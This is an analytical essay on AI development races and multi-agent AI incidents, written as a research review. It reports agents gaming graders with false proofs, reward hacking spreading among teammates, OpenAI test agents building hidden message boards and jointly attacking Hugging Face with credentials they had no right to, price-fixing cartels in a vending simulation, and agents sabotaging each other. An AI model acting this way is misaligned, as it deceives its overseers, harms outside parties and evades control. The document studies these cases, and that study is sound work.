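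Anthropic's condition depends on information about rivals, which leaves it open to another kind of deception. A rival could exaggerate its progress to convince Anthropic that it had lost its lead, which would end its restraint, or hide its progress to keep Anthropic waiting while the rival caught up. The motive to hide seems stronger, though a company trying to impress investors might prefer to exaggerate. In a blackout, Anthropic would have to guess at its rivals' progress, and it would stop waiting if it feared it had lost its lead.

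### Commitments with and without sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) presents an evolutionary model of an AI race in which developers choose whether to join a binding agreement to act safely. Only those who join and then break the agreement face sanctions, either from other developers or from an institution. In the short races the paper covers, this arrangement led to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario.

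The alternative, punishing all risk-taking, can do harm when the risk is worth taking. In Pham and colleagues' race, with a maximum setback risk of 10%, two companies that always choose Unsafe expect about 61 points each, and a rule that forced both to be safe would leave them with 59. With a voluntary agreement, developers can decline to make promises that don't suit them.

This is also its weakness if a disaster would affect everyone. A developer that never signs faces no sanction, and one reckless developer may be enough to cause the disaster.

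Public statements by real companies in 2026 meet only some of the four requirements. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, points to the competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing down together, which they said do not yet exist.

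In September, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Each company therefore knew the others' stated views, but this public agreement did not bind any of them to a particular pace.

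Anthropic's accompanying offer on inspection was more concrete. According to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, it promised outside evaluators desks, badges, laptops and access similar to its own risk staff's. OpenAI said it would do the same. Such evaluators could help rivals see whether a company was complying, which a statement of good intentions can't do. But they would need something definite to check, such as a limit on how fast capabilities may grow, and somebody would have to act on what they found.

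An agreement between a few American companies may also be too narrow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Anthropic thinks a meaningful slowdown would require several leading developers in several countries to agree.

### The missing experiment

A useful experiment could build on the race by Pham and colleagues, in which a program does the arithmetic and records every choice. It would need four companies and a setback that wipes out everyone's earnings. In one version, careful and reckless development would both be equilibria, so talk could help. In another, only reckless development would be an equilibrium.

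Before each round, every company would write a private plan, as in Shi and colleagues' second experiment, and then a message. It could also publicly pledge to develop safely for as long as it sees the others doing so. The chance of another round would stay constant, so no company would know in advance which round was the last. All companies would get the same instructions, except for one truthful sentence about what they can and cannot see.

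| Condition | Messages | Rivals' choices | Rivals' progress | Pledges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Delivered | Visible | Visible | Breakable |
| Blackout | Blocked | Visible | Visible | None |
| Fog over compliance | Delivered | Hidden | Hidden | Breakable |
| Hidden progress | Delivered | Only "pledge kept" or "pledge broken" | Hidden | Breakable |
| Enforced | Delivered | Visible | Visible | Binding |

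Comparing the open condition with the blackout condition would show the combined effect of talk and pledges, and comparing it with the enforced condition would show how much companies lose because they can break their pledges. Another group could receive real messages from a different race, to test whether the content of the messages matters.

The outcomes would be the share of safe choices, the number of disasters and the companies' total earnings. No jury would reward pleasant messages. Models would first have to pass a test on who is ahead and what each choice is worth. The number of races matters more than the number of decisions, since decisions within a race depend on each other. Each condition would need about 90 races to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of races that avoid disaster. The company simulation falls well short of this, with dozens of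 games divided among several scenarios and scoring weights.

Given the race models, the most interesting condition is the one that hides companies' progress from their rivals. If companies cut corners because they can see that a rival is close, disasters should be less common when progress is hidden but broken pledges are still reported. If fear of being caught restrains them, disasters should become more common only when compliance is hidden too.

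## A hundred agents with a public message board, and agents meant to have none

In two other cases from 2026, agents cooperated in ways that harmed others. They involved much larger groups than the four simulated companies, and the work was longer and more open-ended. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents several ways to communicate, and a method of cheating spread among them. OpenAI intended its agents to work in isolation, but about 700 of them attacked another company together.

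### One cheat in a shared library

DeepMind researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, they asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The technology site tbreak reports that the prompt presented the agents as peers at a scientific conference and the problems ranged from easy exercises to open questions.

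The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library, which automatically stored every proof the grading program accepted. The first agent to submit an accepted proof got the credit, and the problem then closed to everyone else. The prompt included a ban on cheating and a warning that submissions designed to get around the checks would earn nothing.

The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then found that it could redefine the symbols in a statement so that a hard conjecture became trivially true, and the grader would still accept the proof. Over the next 27 minutes, the grader accepted false proofs for all 34 remaining problems. That was one every 48 seconds, compared with one every 92 seconds before, even though the remaining problems were presumably the hardest.

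Agents looking in the library for good techniques found Prover-theta's false proofs among the accepted ones and worked out how to copy them, without Prover-theta having to persuade anyone. Messages between agents later spread the method further, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*.

### Fourteen cheats and twenty-four opponents

Nine agents cheated readily, and five refused at first but later joined in. Twenty-four refused and opposed the cheating in some way, and 62 never noticed it. Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating, 14 took part and 24 opposed it.

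The five converts had seen other agents cheat without being punished, and one wrote that the warning in the prompt "now appears to be a bluff". Their change of mind makes sense if they cared only about credit. Suppose an agent has a chance h of proving a problem honestly before another agent takes it, and the grader catches a cheat with probability q. Honest work earns h credits on average and cheating earns 1 − q, so cheating earns more when q is below 1 − h. Each false proof in the library was evidence that q was low, and each problem lost to a faster cheat lowered h.

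The threatened penalty was also weak. If an agent can't solve a problem, h is zero, and losing the credit for a rejected submission leaves it no worse off than giving up. Cheating is then worth trying even if the grader catches nearly every attempt.

Among the opponents, Prover-beta audited the library, told three peers privately that the proofs were fake, filed complaints and stopped work until the organisers restored order. Prover-rho reproduced the flaw in a private test but didn't use it. It warned everyone on the public board, sent the organisers a bug report and quit. Others demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats. Several opponents and a few of the cheats proposed repairs to the grader.

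None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody read the complaints during the run, and the agents had no power to remove a false proof or impose sanctions like those in Diplomacy. Prover-rho also posted its public warning too late, when by its own account cheats had already taken every problem. A boycott was also a poor response, because it left more problems for the cheats.

These counts come from a single run in which 100 copies of one model influenced each other, so they are a weak guide to how often such agents would cheat or object. The Next Web and tbreak report that the same split appeared in other runs, but neither gives figures for those runs.

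The Next Web also concludes that cutting off communication would have prevented the audit but not the cheating. This is only partly convincing. Prover-theta found the flaw by itself and might have taken many problems alone, but other agents learned the method from the library. The study had no group without a library or messages, so it can't show how many agents would have cheated in isolation.

### What a warning can do

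In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used controlled experiments to study how a cheat spreads. Agents received programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. Their instructions forbade them to tailor their code to the test and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly.

Some models cheated far more often when they saw one teammate's cheat marked as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

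Warnings from honest agents had much more effect than endorsements from cheating ones. When Luna agents could see another agent's cheating that nobody had marked as accepted or rejected, 54 of 84 cheated. The number was 53 when the cheating agent also sent a message endorsing its approach, and 18 when an honest teammate sent a warning. But in a separate comparison where the cheating was recorded as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

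DeepMind's opponents were in this less favourable position, because the library held only accepted work. Being able to correct the record might have helped them somewhat. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

Even a reliable reviewer may not stop a cheat from spreading if other agents can still see it, because a rejected cheat shows them how to pass the test. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat.

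But cheating doesn't always spread. Vaid built networks of 256 Luna agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Most of these experiments used Luna, so the figures may also be quite different for Gemini.

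### Agents meant to work alone

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI meant each one to work in isolation, but the isolation failed. It invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in about five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

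Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents were on the board, more than the investigators counted. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the agents that used the board had tasks they couldn't solve. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. These agents had the same incentive as a DeepMind agent facing an impossible proof, since honest work would earn them nothing.

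The agents were looking for a general way to fool the grading program, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked. Much of this effort was unnecessary even for cheating, because the agents had already worked out answers that would have earned full marks. But they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had no such check. The false belief came from a published paper about the test, and the message board helped it spread as agents repeated it to newcomers without lying.

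### What peers' messages changed

When the attack began, 533 agents were already established on the board, and over 90% of them soon joined in. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 joined to get information about the grader or access to it, 25 because they had an assignment from another agent or were following a division of labour, and 21 to help their peers. Some gave more than one reason. So most had a selfish motive for joining, and other agents supplied the method and an example to follow. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

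Some agents also volunteered, sometimes under pressure, for experiments that could help the group but make them fail their own task. One agent hesitated because it still had a large budget left, and others urged it to make the sacrifice. It agreed, reasoning that its own chances of success might already be close to zero.

Wijk and colleagues saw no agents trying to free-ride on the others' work. Some agents on the board helped others without being told to, even though it put them at a real disadvantage. This contrasts sharply with the o3 agents that withheld information despite instructions to cooperate.

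The agents developed rules for working together, including assignments, holds and vetoes, but didn't always use them well. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. It took their silence as consent, whereas Gray's generals held back when they heard nothing.

Another weakness was that any agent could post under any name. One accidentally impersonated another and set off an action it hadn't intended. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and the board carried 429 signed messages. A signature can prove which agent wrote a message, but it doesn't bind that agent to keep a promise. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

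The 90% figure doesn't mean that messages from peers would draw in nine out of ten ordinary agents. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% of them were on the board. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Other agents' behaviour may have given them an excuse for what they were inclined to do anyway. Vaid's experiments are better evidence that exposure itself changes behaviour, because those agents didn't choose whether to see a cheat.

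### Who objected

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One called it malicious and did not take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but went on using credentials it had no right to use. A third asked the board whether it should email a real person for access to a dataset, and complied when another agent vetoed this as social engineering.

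No agent tried to alert a human. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some raised concerns with the board, treating it as the proper authority.

These findings are less certain than the precise figures suggest. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. The model made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it studied, and was one of the models involved in the attack. It could have missed some objections, though widespread dissent would have been hard to miss.

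The near-absence of dissent is the sharpest contrast with DeepMind's agents, but the two cases differ in almost every respect.

| | DeepMind | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Task | Mathematical proofs | Exploiting software weaknesses |
| Instructions | Collaborate and don't cheat | Use only the specified weakness |
| Official channels between agents | Board, private messages and library | None |
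| Who the wrongdoing harmed | Honest agents in the same group | An outside company |
| Agents taking part | 14 of 100 | About 700 of the 1,200 on the board |
| Opposition | 24 agents | A few refusals and vetoes |

Who was harmed may explain much of the difference between the two cases. Each false proof took a problem away from DeepMind's honest agents, so they had a selfish reason to object as well as a moral one. On OpenAI's board, a successful cheat would have helped every agent with an impossible task, and Hugging Face had no agent there to object. A group can police harm to its own members fairly well and still do nothing to protect outsiders.

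### Do closed channels create hidden ones?

Clark suggests giving agents an official place to communicate, because they tend to improvise one otherwise and people can monitor an official channel. An earlier incident Clark describes fits this argument. In June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, although they were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. They used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions.

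Agents without an official channel sometimes build their own, and can rebuild it quickly. OpenAI erased an earlier board on 6 July without recognising its importance. Agents started another within a day of the tests resuming.

Impossible tasks seem to have been a more immediate cause than the lack of a channel. None of the ExploitGym agents had an official way to talk to each other, yet those with solvable tasks hardly appeared on the board. Instructions and safeguards also matter. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that attempts to break into infrastructure could become over 100 times rarer when the models ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software.

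OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they generalised from this to improvised channels when the tool was missing. In some cases, training then rewarded the improvised communication. The internal research model had also trained during a period when an earlier unofficial board was in use. If this account is right, training with a legitimate channel helped to produce a hidden one. Removing the tool may still have triggered the behaviour, but an agent that had never learned that collaboration helps might not have looked for a substitute.

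An official channel wouldn't always be practical either. ExploitGym was supposed to measure what each agent could do alone, and sharing answers on an official board would have ruined the measurement. Agents might also have used the board for the same cheating, since false proofs spread very efficiently through DeepMind's official library.

The case for a channel from agents to people is stronger. An agent could use it to report an impossible task or raise the alarm about an attack it saw. Such a channel doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Vaid's agents could all report the faulty test, but many cheated instead. Somebody also has to read the reports. DeepMind's agents had a complaints line, but nobody monitored it during the run. OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to an improvised board in June, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

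Developers can improve both isolation and channels. Axios reports that researchers think security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. These two cases can't show how much difference an official channel makes. Testing that would require giving the same models the same impossible tasks, with a monitored board for only half of them.

### Price cartels among vending machines

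The harm to outsiders is easier to see in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs in which AI agents run competing vending machines at the same location. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there to fix prices, so the sellers cooperated at their customers' expense.

A later game matched GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. According to a TechCrunch account relayed by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

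Suppose customers buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are the same. For every three customers, each seller earns 65 cents if all keep the agreement. If only Sol undercuts, it serves all three customers and earns $1.92, while the others earn nothing. The sellers are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. Sol's proposal resembles the one Farrell and Rabin's firm could make while planning to cheat.

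Customers' interests are opposed to the sellers'. If competition drove the price down to cost, each customer would save 65 cents. Sol's betrayal saves them only one cent at first, but if the others retaliate by undercutting Sol, the price could keep falling. Customers would then benefit from the broken promises and be hurt by a mechanism that made the sellers keep them.

A pact between AI developers to slow down is like a price floor in that rivals agree to hold back and each may gain by cheating. Unlike a price floor, a slowdown benefits the public if it prevents a disaster, but it makes customers worse off if it only protects the leading companies' profits. Evidence that developers kept a safety commitment would therefore not be enough to show that the commitment was good.

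### Avoiding conflict without inviting collusion

Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that training agents to avoid one of these problems can make another worse. An agent trained to help a group may defer to it even when the group is doing something wrong. OpenAI's explanation of its message board fits this concern. An agent trained to compete may lie, exploit others or try to gain power over them. Agents rewarded for their apparent contribution to a team may claim credit they haven't earned or hide their work so that others can't take credit for it.

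Training agents to resist exploitation may have its own risks. In the vending machine case, Anderson reports that Claude began to lie, form cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. Anthropic blamed this training and other training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out for Claude Opus 4.8. This is evidence that the training was responsible, but it doesn't show which part.

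Agents can also come into conflict without being trained to compete. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, Claude agents shared a codebase but had instructions to convert it to different programming languages. They tried to shut each other down, and some resorted to sabotage. Unlike the agents on OpenAI's board, which needed to be more willing to refuse, these agents could have used more willingness to compromise.

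Anderson doubts that adding another model to penalise bad behaviour would solve the problem. As long as collusion earns a high reward, training may teach agents to collude more subtly or to hide it from the grader. Rewarding agents only for what they achieve legitimately would be better, but that requires detecting the cheating.

The tension may be less severe than this suggests, because agents don't have to choose between helping every peer and fighting them. In DeepMind's study, the opponents shared a library with the cheats and still refused to copy them. Claude Opus 5.5 could read its teammates' accepted cheats and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model that refuses in one setting may not in another. Refusing to tailor code to a faulty test is also much easier than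 judging whether a deal between companies will harm third parties.
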